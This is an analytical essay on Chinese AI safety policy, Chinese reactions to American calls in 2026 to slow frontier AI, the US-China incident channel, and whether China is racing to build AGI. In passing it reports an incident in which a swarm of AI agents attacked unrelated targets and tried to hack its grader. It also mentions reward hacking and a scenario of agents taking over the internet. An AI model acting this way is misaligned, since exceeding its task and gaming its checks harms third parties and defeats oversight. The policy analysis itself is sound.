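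The framework shows what a respected Chinese lab considers good practice, but it doesn't bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. Paul Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The lab also builds its own models, so rivals have reason to be wary of giving it access. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make catastrophic risk evaluations and frontier safety policies compulsory for companies.

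### Why companies do less than the framework asks

The CAC's compulsory tests cover political answers but not deception or loss of control, so a company with few safety staff will sensibly assign them to content first. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions more.

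Thorough testing also uses computing power that developers need for training and for serving customers. An article in Lawfare reports that practically every AI researcher its authors met in China complained of a shortage. Several people told Graylin that American export controls make companies more likely to cut corners on safety, and that Washington would supply more chips if it cared about safety. The shortage is real, but companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument, and they might not spend the additional computing power on safety tests.

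Open release brings in users, which gives companies another reason to avoid strict limits. According to another Lawfare article, American businesses choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, run on the customer's own hardware and perform well in cybersecurity. Graylin found that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on foreign demand. Company leaders told him the government was not pressing them to close their models, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as commercial. A red line that blocked an open release could therefore deprive a developer of its main source of growth. The industry pledge avoids this conflict because it commits companies only to "appropriate" precautions with open-source models.

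Some companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September and that Moonshot put limits on cyber offence in Kimi in October. It also described DeepSeek's work against "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. These steps address particular dangers, and they are better evidence of what each company takes seriously than whether it has signed a general pledge, which Moonshot has not.

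The word "safety" in a company announcement can mislead. ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety in 2026, which Concordia's newsletter called a "new safety department". According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the unit grew out of a data team and, among other things, finds and cleans training data, produces synthetic data and checks quality. Its head previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department may take on tests for dangerous capabilities, but TechNode does not mention any.

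## The reaction to American calls for a slowdown in 2026

While Z.ai and Moonshot were restricting particular releases, some American executives were asking the whole industry for *pacing*, their term for deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said that safety might require it. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but officials did not respond. Within days of Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, the Foreign Ministry and two state newspapers attacked him, and some foreign readers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on AI safety altogether.

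### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

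He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training. Each company would give a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

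China matters most to the agreement among democracies. Amodei reasons that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects that kept going would otherwise overtake them. If American models were nine months ahead, American companies could slow down by nine months at most. He therefore wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one.

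In Amodei's argument, the chip controls provide the time for a slowdown, at least until China joins it, though someone could support the evaluators and still oppose the controls. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had argued that American action on chips and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and that such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A Chinese official who read both texts could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted China to negotiate while it was behind in AI.

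### What the Chinese replies attacked

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown at a press conference on 14 September. According to Global Times, he said that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He was criticising the alarm in Amodei's essay and its hostility towards China. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not discuss evaluators or speed limits, or say whether China would slow down if others did.

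*Global Times* concentrated on the measures against Chinese companies. Its first response, translated in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), called the essay a "Cold War script" that hid plans to contain China behind an apparent "voice of reason". In a 16 September article, it extended the charge to American politicians who opposed a slowdown, arguing that they and Amodei both wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in the article, came closest to discussing pacing itself. He predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Many Americans would share his doubt that the plan could work.

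*China Daily* attacked the American view of AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest". According to Sheehan and Zhuang, both newspapers also objected to Amodei's plan to hold Chinese companies back and then use the American lead to build a global safety regime. They saw the plan as a thinly disguised way to exclude China from rule-making. They accused American companies of smearing China to justify export controls, enormous spending and regulations that would keep out American competitors. That accusation is self-serving, but Western journalists have made similar ones. Transformer reported that the story of a race with China was undermining international cooperation, and quoted Samm Sacks asking whose agendas the rivalry serves.

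These replies rank low among official statements, but some readers gave them far more weight. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that Xi had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The phrase looks like another translation of "Cold War script". If so, Alberto presented a newspaper's jibe as Xi's position. He concluded that the slowdown would not happen, partly because the leaders of both countries had refused it.

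The replies are informative despite their low rank. The ministry and both newspapers made closely related objections within a few days, which would have been unlikely if the leadership had welcomed the essay. The replies are good evidence that Beijing dislikes a slowdown combined with chip controls, but much weaker evidence of its view of a slowdown without those controls, which Amodei had not offered.

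### Rejection or scepticism?

In a study published on 19 November, Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and touched only lightly on pacing. They argue that when a technology proposal comes with an attack on the Party, officials will always answer the attack. Beijing did not reply in June and July to the earlier calls for a slowdown, which gives this explanation some support. But Amodei's essay was also more prominent, and the ministry commented on it because someone asked.

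Sheehan and Zhuang understate how closely the attack on China was tied to the proposal. Amodei hoped the chip controls would make a slowdown feasible, so a Chinese official who objected to them was also objecting to part of his plan for a slowdown.

The study mainly contributes evidence from outside the government. Sheehan and Zhuang read the Chinese technology and business press, and found that much of the coverage was factual and described the positions of different American executives. They also spoke to people who work on AI policy in China. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private conversations, some influential people said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response. But Sheehan and Zhuang add that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

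This evidence has limits. Like Carnegie's other interviews, the private conversations are hard to check, and Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank are probably more interested in cooperation than their colleagues. A factual article about Altman's views is weak evidence of its author's opinion. The experts' influence is also uncertain, because advisers can hold a view for years before the officials they advise adopt it, as happened with human control of AI.

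Doubts about Amodei's motives are not unique to China, which supports the choice of the word "scepticism". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf favours regulation and asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. A Chinese commentator could raise the same suspicion without following an official line or dismissing the risks.

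There are nevertheless good reasons to take the official refusal at face value. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms, according to a Guardian article summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Su thinks Beijing considers AI essential to national sovereignty and sees the calls as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Chan asks why China would agree to slow down if its policymakers do not think a crisis is imminent, and notes that Chinese companies are trying to speed up to close the gap. Even before Amodei's essay, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. China also has an obvious reason to continue, because it is catching up. Stanford University's figures put its best model only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one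 in March.

This argument rests on China's interests and on years of policy that treats slow development as a threat to national security, not on *Global Times*, so it would be nearly as strong if Guo had been more polite. But it is only about the speed of development. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, whom Enikos also quotes from the Guardian, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. He said this in the week that TC260 published its third framework and Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks appeared. A government can share much of Amodei's diagnosis and agree to exchange information about dangerous models, yet still refuse to delay its own. Those who concluded early on that China had rejected safety cooperation did not separate these positions.

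### What Chinese readers had already seen

Amodei was well known in China before September. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines how mainland media covered four Western essays on advanced AI, including one Amodei published in January. The researcher, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 articles and posts and recorded whether each took a position on the essay and whether it mentioned US-China competition.

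| Essay | Main subject | Chinese items | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Keeping American dominance through a vast state project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States deterring each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | A race between America and China to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
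| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The best summaries came from specialist accounts on the social network WeChat, such as AI Era, which described Amodei as "gentle and elegant". State-affiliated outlets took little interest, although one of them, The Paper, covered two of the essays.

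The researcher classed 85 per cent of the items as neutral and found the coverage serious and sympathetic. An item was neutral if it took no position, so the figure does not show that Chinese readers agreed with the essays. The view counts are only a rough guide to the number of readers, because one person may have read several items. The study shows that people in China who follow AI closely can read about loss of control in Chinese, often in alarming terms.

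Chinese readers read less about their own government. Only 43 per cent of the items mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, though it was a central theme of all four essays. Among items about Amodei's essay, only 18 per cent mentioned it. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The researcher thinks that editors were mostly censoring themselves, since the originals were freely available and some items discussed China directly. Editors may also have thought that their readers cared more about technology than about geopolitics.

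In January, Chinese editors removed Amodei's hostile remarks about the Party but kept his warnings about AI. In September, the state newspapers made his hostility their main subject. A foreigner who judged Chinese opinion by the September editorials would miss the earlier, friendlier coverage. But the study came out in May, so it does not show whether editors still treated Amodei as kindly after the Foreign Ministry criticised him.

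### The September summit and the incident channel

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit less than two weeks after the essay appeared. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Trump had his own reasons to claim Chinese support, so his statement is poor evidence of what Xi thinks. In his opening remarks Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He uses this phrase often, and it implies no particular pace of AI development.

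In a fact sheet reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. China therefore accepted official talks on AI risk ten days after calling Amodei's proposal fearmongering. This is hard to reconcile with the view that it had rejected all cooperation, although the talks commit it to very little.

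"Super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is Trump's preferred term for AI, and its use does not mean that Beijing has officially accepted the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use the term, but when they met again in November, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still wrote "AI", at least in the version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

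Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested some answers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

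On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA could not find it in any written statement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

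By December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was uncertain. The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Less senior officials may have met without publicity. So far, the dialogue is proof only that the two governments agreed to exchange safety information, not that they are doing so.

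### The Hong Kong forum

In December, several of China's best-known AI advisers discussed the slowdown at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. By then, Amodei and Altman had published further essays in which both said their companies had slowed internal development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount" and argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry and should try to make AI trustworthy. The Free Press Journal reported that senior Chinese figures had "rejected" the calls to slow down.

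That seems a fair description of Gao, but he also made an exception, saying that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao had co-written a paper on the dangers of AGI in 2021, so this was probably more than a polite concession. It is also fairly close to a later proposal by Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes, among its principles for legislation, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two men would not restrict exactly the same systems, because an AI system could improve its abilities without changing its goals, but they might still have more to discuss than Gao's slogan suggests.

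Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He shared the state newspapers' suspicion of Amodei but also called for mandatory incident reporting, pointing to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He wanted China and the United States to make their new channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents companies must report. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

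The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, much as TC260 had written in September. Together, Gao's and Gong's views match Sheehan and Zhuang's findings: distrust of the Americans asking for a slowdown, no wish to slow the whole industry, and interest in narrower safety measures.

### What each reading recommends

An American government that takes the Chinese refusal at face value has reason to keep Chinese companies as far behind as it can. Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But Amodei's November essay welcomes the incident channel and still asks Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The September replies suggest that Beijing will keep resisting that combination.

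Qian raises a different problem with the argument that the United States should widen its lead before slowing down. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked its supporters how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up or even winning. If no lead ever feels safe, people can use the argument to postpone a slowdown indefinitely, whatever China does.

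Analysts who see scepticism in China have more reason to support continued talks. If doubts about American motives are the main obstacle, China would probably be more receptive to proposals for shared testing or incident reporting when they are not accompanied by new measures against Chinese companies. The AI Frontiers study recommends that official and unofficial dialogues spend less time explaining basic risks, which many Chinese participants will already know, and move sooner to practical ways of governing AI.

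Sheehan had outlined such an approach in July and called it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other did, because doing so serves its own security. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Officials and experts would warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Americans could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

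Under Sheehan's approach, the Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say that they take a risk "very seriously", but detailed discussion tends to reveal whether the other side has thought about a danger and worked on safeguards. He wants each government to gain confidence in the other's understanding, which he distinguishes from confidence in its intentions. He would also refuse to trade chips for safety promises, and would walk away if that were all Chinese officials wanted, because a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do the work badly.

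One objection is that safety discussions can help a rival build better AI, because testing for a dangerous ability can require knowing how to create it. Sheehan accepts this and would share only methods that add much more to safety than to capability, such as, in his example, a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to argue about each case, and cautious ones might share very little.

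Officials may also understand a danger and do nothing about it. Sheehan concedes that good answers in a meeting do not guarantee action, and recommends weighing them against the other side's interests. Those interests include developing AI quickly, so the method may leave American officials about as unsure of China's plans as before.

Working in parallel does not slow anyone down, and this is the most serious difficulty with Sheehan's plan. The plan could do a great deal of good with few drawbacks if better tests and safeguards can keep up with AI. But if Amodei is right that progress has become too fast, the two countries could exchange excellent tests and still lose control, because neither would dare to wait for the results. Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. A real slowdown would need checks that work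 between rivals, and the two governments have yet to define the incidents they promised to report.

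## Is China racing to build AGI? Opposed readings of the same evidence

How Chinese leaders respond to warnings about frontier models probably depends on what they want AI for. Leaders racing to build AGI would believe that it is possible and hugely powerful. They might fear losing control of it and still refuse to slow down, in case the United States built it first. Leaders who mainly want to use existing AI in factories and hospitals would lose less by accepting limits on the most advanced models, but they might also think the danger is distant and leave the Americans to deal with it. Whether China is racing to build AGI also affects the American debate about a slowdown, because a rival that isn't trying to build AGI is less likely to use the delay to get there first.

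Analysts have reached opposite conclusions about this from much the same plans, institutes and company statements.

### How Washington read the 2017 plan

The State Council said in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 that China should become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies and defence contractors noticed at once, according to Transformer. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

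Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI now mentions the 2030 goal, usually as evidence that Beijing directs the capital, mobilises the companies and patiently carries out its plan. Lin thinks market forces have mattered just as much. China has about 5,100 AI companies, which compete so fiercely that profits disappear. When ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Provincial governments intensify the rivalry by backing competing local champions.

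China could also reach its 2030 goal of world leadership in AI without building AGI, through excellent robots, cheap models and widespread use of AI. The leaders who approved the goal were thinking mostly of applications.

### The case that Beijing wants AGI

In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The recommendation shows how seriously some people in Washington took that possibility, but it is poor evidence of what Beijing was doing because it is a proposal for American spending.

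The most detailed case that China is racing to build AGI comes from the Jamestown Foundation. Johnson (2025), *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the Party wants both breakthroughs in general AI and wide use of AI across the economy, and that each aim supports the other. On this view, a plan full of applications is not evidence against a race for AGI, because using AI brings the growth and legitimacy that sustain the research.

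Johnson traces China's pursuit of AGI from the 2017 plan, which listed "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research subjects. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city introduced measures in 2023 to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and held a competition that drew more than 300 project teams. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

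Company leaders have been more direct about AGI than officials. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors much the same about AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tang Jie of Z.ai called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

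Johnson's evidence is good for cities and companies but much thinner for the central government. He concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, but argues that Xi's call for frontier breakthroughs "presupposed" the ambition. He also dates AGI's entry into national industrial strategy to a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry. But the ministry's phrase was 通用大模型, "general large models". Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a passage from the March 2026 five-year plan that uses that phrase for one goal and 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, for another. The plan's drafters evidently distinguished the two, so the ministry was probably not talking about AGI.

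The same passage, published five months after Johnson's paper, is some of the best evidence for his argument. In it, the central government encourages researchers to "explore pathways" towards AGI. This is a national endorsement, though it sets no deadline and promises no money.

### The case that adoption comes first

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Gong Ke, the adviser who later spoke at the Hong Kong forum, explained the plan at Davos in January 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he said that the plan does not mention AGI or chips, and that the government understood the importance of both but put more emphasis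 on getting AI into production and daily life.

Gong, a Chinese adviser speaking to foreigners abroad, had reason to make his country's plans sound unthreatening. But his description of the text is easy to check, and Transformer also found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it.

Johnson reads the same document as "effectively" making applied AGI a national benchmark, because it orders the use of agents and large models throughout the economy. His conclusion depends on counting capable agents as a form of AGI. By a definition this broad, most governments that promote AI would be racing to build AGI, and we could infer little about Beijing's aims from the term.

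Matt Sheehan told Thompson that he thinks Xi sees AI as an enabler for a huge range of industries, and that the leadership cares about it more than any other technology. Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is close, but Sheehan says China's leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion in the same way. He also told Transformer that they have long asked what AI could do for their economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

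Kyle Chan made a similar argument to a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026. In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he said that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, though some companies talked about it. He described several other races, to make models efficient, to get people to use them and to put them into machines. A shortage of advanced chips partly explains these choices, because companies with few of them have to design models that need less computation, for example by activating only part of the network for each piece of text.

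Chan did find a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for semiconductors in China. The state supports makers of chipmaking equipment, and Huawei coordinates a network of factories. Domestic companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. Better chips would help with both AGI and factory robots, so the programme fits either reading. It is an example of national mobilisation in China, and nobody has documented a comparable one for AGI.

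The official plans of 2026 also put AGI well behind adoption. In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, Johanna Costigan noted that the government's annual work report didn't mention AGI. She infers that officials consider it worth exploring over several years but not urgent. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. AGI's modest place is more significant because AI as a whole has clearly become central to policy.

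The absence of an AGI project from the "AI+" plan is limited evidence about whether one exists. The plan is about using AI, so it would be an odd place to announce AGI research, and a government that wanted to keep such a project secret would not put it in any public plan.

### Companies, robots and a slower road

Some analysts think the argument mixes up several questions. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian tells readers to ask what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China before deciding how seriously China takes AGI. Her example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles". The term attracts customers and probably subsidies, so the competitions that Johnson lists may show little more than that the term is fashionable.

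Chorzempa's view that the companies take AGI more seriously than most people think is therefore compatible with Chan's view of the government. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) describes Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they have come to expect AGI but not yet artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. A company with those beliefs could race hard towards AGI without much fear of what might come next.

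Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy, thinks the two countries also expect different routes to AGI. Silicon Valley tends to expect a sudden explosion of intelligence as software improves itself, while Chinese scientists more often expect human-level intelligence to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Each country favours the route that suits its resources, since the United States has plenty of chips and China has a deep supply chain for robots. BIGAI fits the Chinese pattern, since its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI.

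CSET's *China's Embodied AI* documents state support for this approach and finds both commercial motives and a belief that it leads to AGI. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, developers in Wuhan hope that data from all human activity in the city will help general AI emerge. If they are right, deploying AI is itself AGI research. This supports Johnson's argument better than his own reading of "AI+" does, but it does not show that the Politburo shares the developers' hopes.

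Other Chinese researchers are working on the route that Qian associates with Silicon Valley. In September 2026 a team with members from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab published a five-stage road map for self-improving AI. In the first stage, a model only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses how to upgrade itself and what new information to seek, and in the last stage it keeps refining the methods AI uses to improve. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that the team found the path clearer in software engineering than in robotics. The team called for verified test environments and gave no timetable.

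The route to AGI matters for safety. Progress through robots would probably be slow and visible, leaving time to correct mistakes. Self-improving software could advance much faster, and its progress would be harder for outsiders to see.

### Ambition, money, computing power and results

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of evidence as equivalent. The table sorts the main evidence by who is behind it and what it concerns.

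| Evidence | Who is behind it | What it concerns | What it says about AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 goal in the 2017 plan | Central government | Ambition | Asks for world leadership in AI |
| "AI+" plan, 2025 | Central government | Ambition | Does not mention it |
| Five-year plan, 2026 | Central government | Ambition | Encourages exploring pathways to it |
| BIGAI | Ministries and Beijing city | Money | Pursues it, with doubts about language models |
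| Beijing's 2023 measures | City | Ambition and computing power | Names it as a goal |
| Wu's and Liang's statements | Companies | Ambition | Name it as a goal |
| Z.ai's self-training system | Company | Money | Funds one possible route |
| Kimi K3's ranking | Company | Results | Shows skill, but not whether AGI is the aim |

The spending figures are large, but they are weak evidence of whether China is racing to build AGI. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report that Enikos summarised. That total covers 24 years and AI companies of every kind. American private investment came to $285 billion in 2025 alone. Wilkins (2026), in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, gives $258.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, and the two American figures may differ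 only because two digits were swapped. Comparing only private investment understates China's spending, since state money fills part of the gap.

Chinese money is also going into both routes to AGI. Z.ai said in September 2026 that it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Chinese companies working on AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) in the first half of the year, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*. Their investors may be interested in robot sales rather than AGI.

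The evidence on computing power is harder to explain away, because a serious attempt at AGI by the American method would need a great deal of computing power in one place. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. Chinese executives at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 thought American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, boasted at Davos that her company was efficient enough to build comparable models with 1 per cent of the resources of leading laboratories, but her claim also shows how few resources Moonshot has.

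Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power. The five-year plan does call for a national computing network, which Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, describes as a way to send work to underused data centres. That would reduce waste, but it is very different from assembling chips for one enormous project. The plan also proposes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters. If the state built these and reserved them for one or two laboratories, Johnson's reading would be much more convincing. The city of Beijing already gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. This helps start-ups but is tiny beside the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

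Chinese models have performed impressively, but their rankings have been unstable. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models. Alvin Graylin, whose *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that there is no finish line, put the American lead at two or three months that spring, while Freedom Frequency put it at six to nine months in November. In January Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. None of this settles what Beijing wants, since Chinese companies would release strong models whether the country was racing to build AGI first or trying to follow closely behind.

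The adoption targets deserve the same scepticism. An essay in *Foreign Policy*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika summarised, notes that it is unclear what the 70 and 90 per cent figures measure. Minval Politika's summary of an essay in *Foreign Affairs* describes China's use of AI as shallow. Small hospitals that tried DeepSeek's model lacked the information systems to collect the data it needed, and American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones. So the government has not yet shown that it can get AI widely adopted either, though it has given officials far more definite orders about adoption than about AGI.

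On balance, Chan and Sheehan describe the central government better than Johnson does. Some companies are clearly trying to build AGI, some cities subsidise work labelled AGI, and the national leadership seems to be keeping AGI as a long-term option while pushing for wide use of AI now. DeepSeek can fairly be described as racing to build AGI, but the public evidence doesn't support saying the same of the Chinese state.

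### Mistaking ambitions for achievements

In December 2026 Qian examined several advantages that people often attribute to China and argued that Americans overestimate its position because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

One is talent. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both came back from the United States, but they are exceptions. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

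China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace missing chips. Chinese-language content makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web, and platforms such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting their content. Laboratories in both countries therefore start with much the same, mostly Western, internet text. Recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training, which need specialised data, and the Chinese industry that supplies such data is still young.

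Qian concludes that none of these advantages would let China take the lead during a slowdown. Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of a year or so. Over a decade, electricity could matter a good deal if Chinese factories learned to make enough advanced chips. She also writes mainly about what China can do, and a country can race even when it is far behind, so Johnson could accept all her figures and still be right about Beijing's intentions.

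The Foreign Policy essay compares the present alarm to the "missile gap" of the 1950s. The US Air Force used estimates of Soviet factory capacity to predict that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The prediction was wrong, and it relied on the kind of inference from resources to results that Qian criticises.

### Who used the race story

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell about how American technology companies have used the race with China in lobbying. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed a California bill on safety testing, claiming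 the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal.

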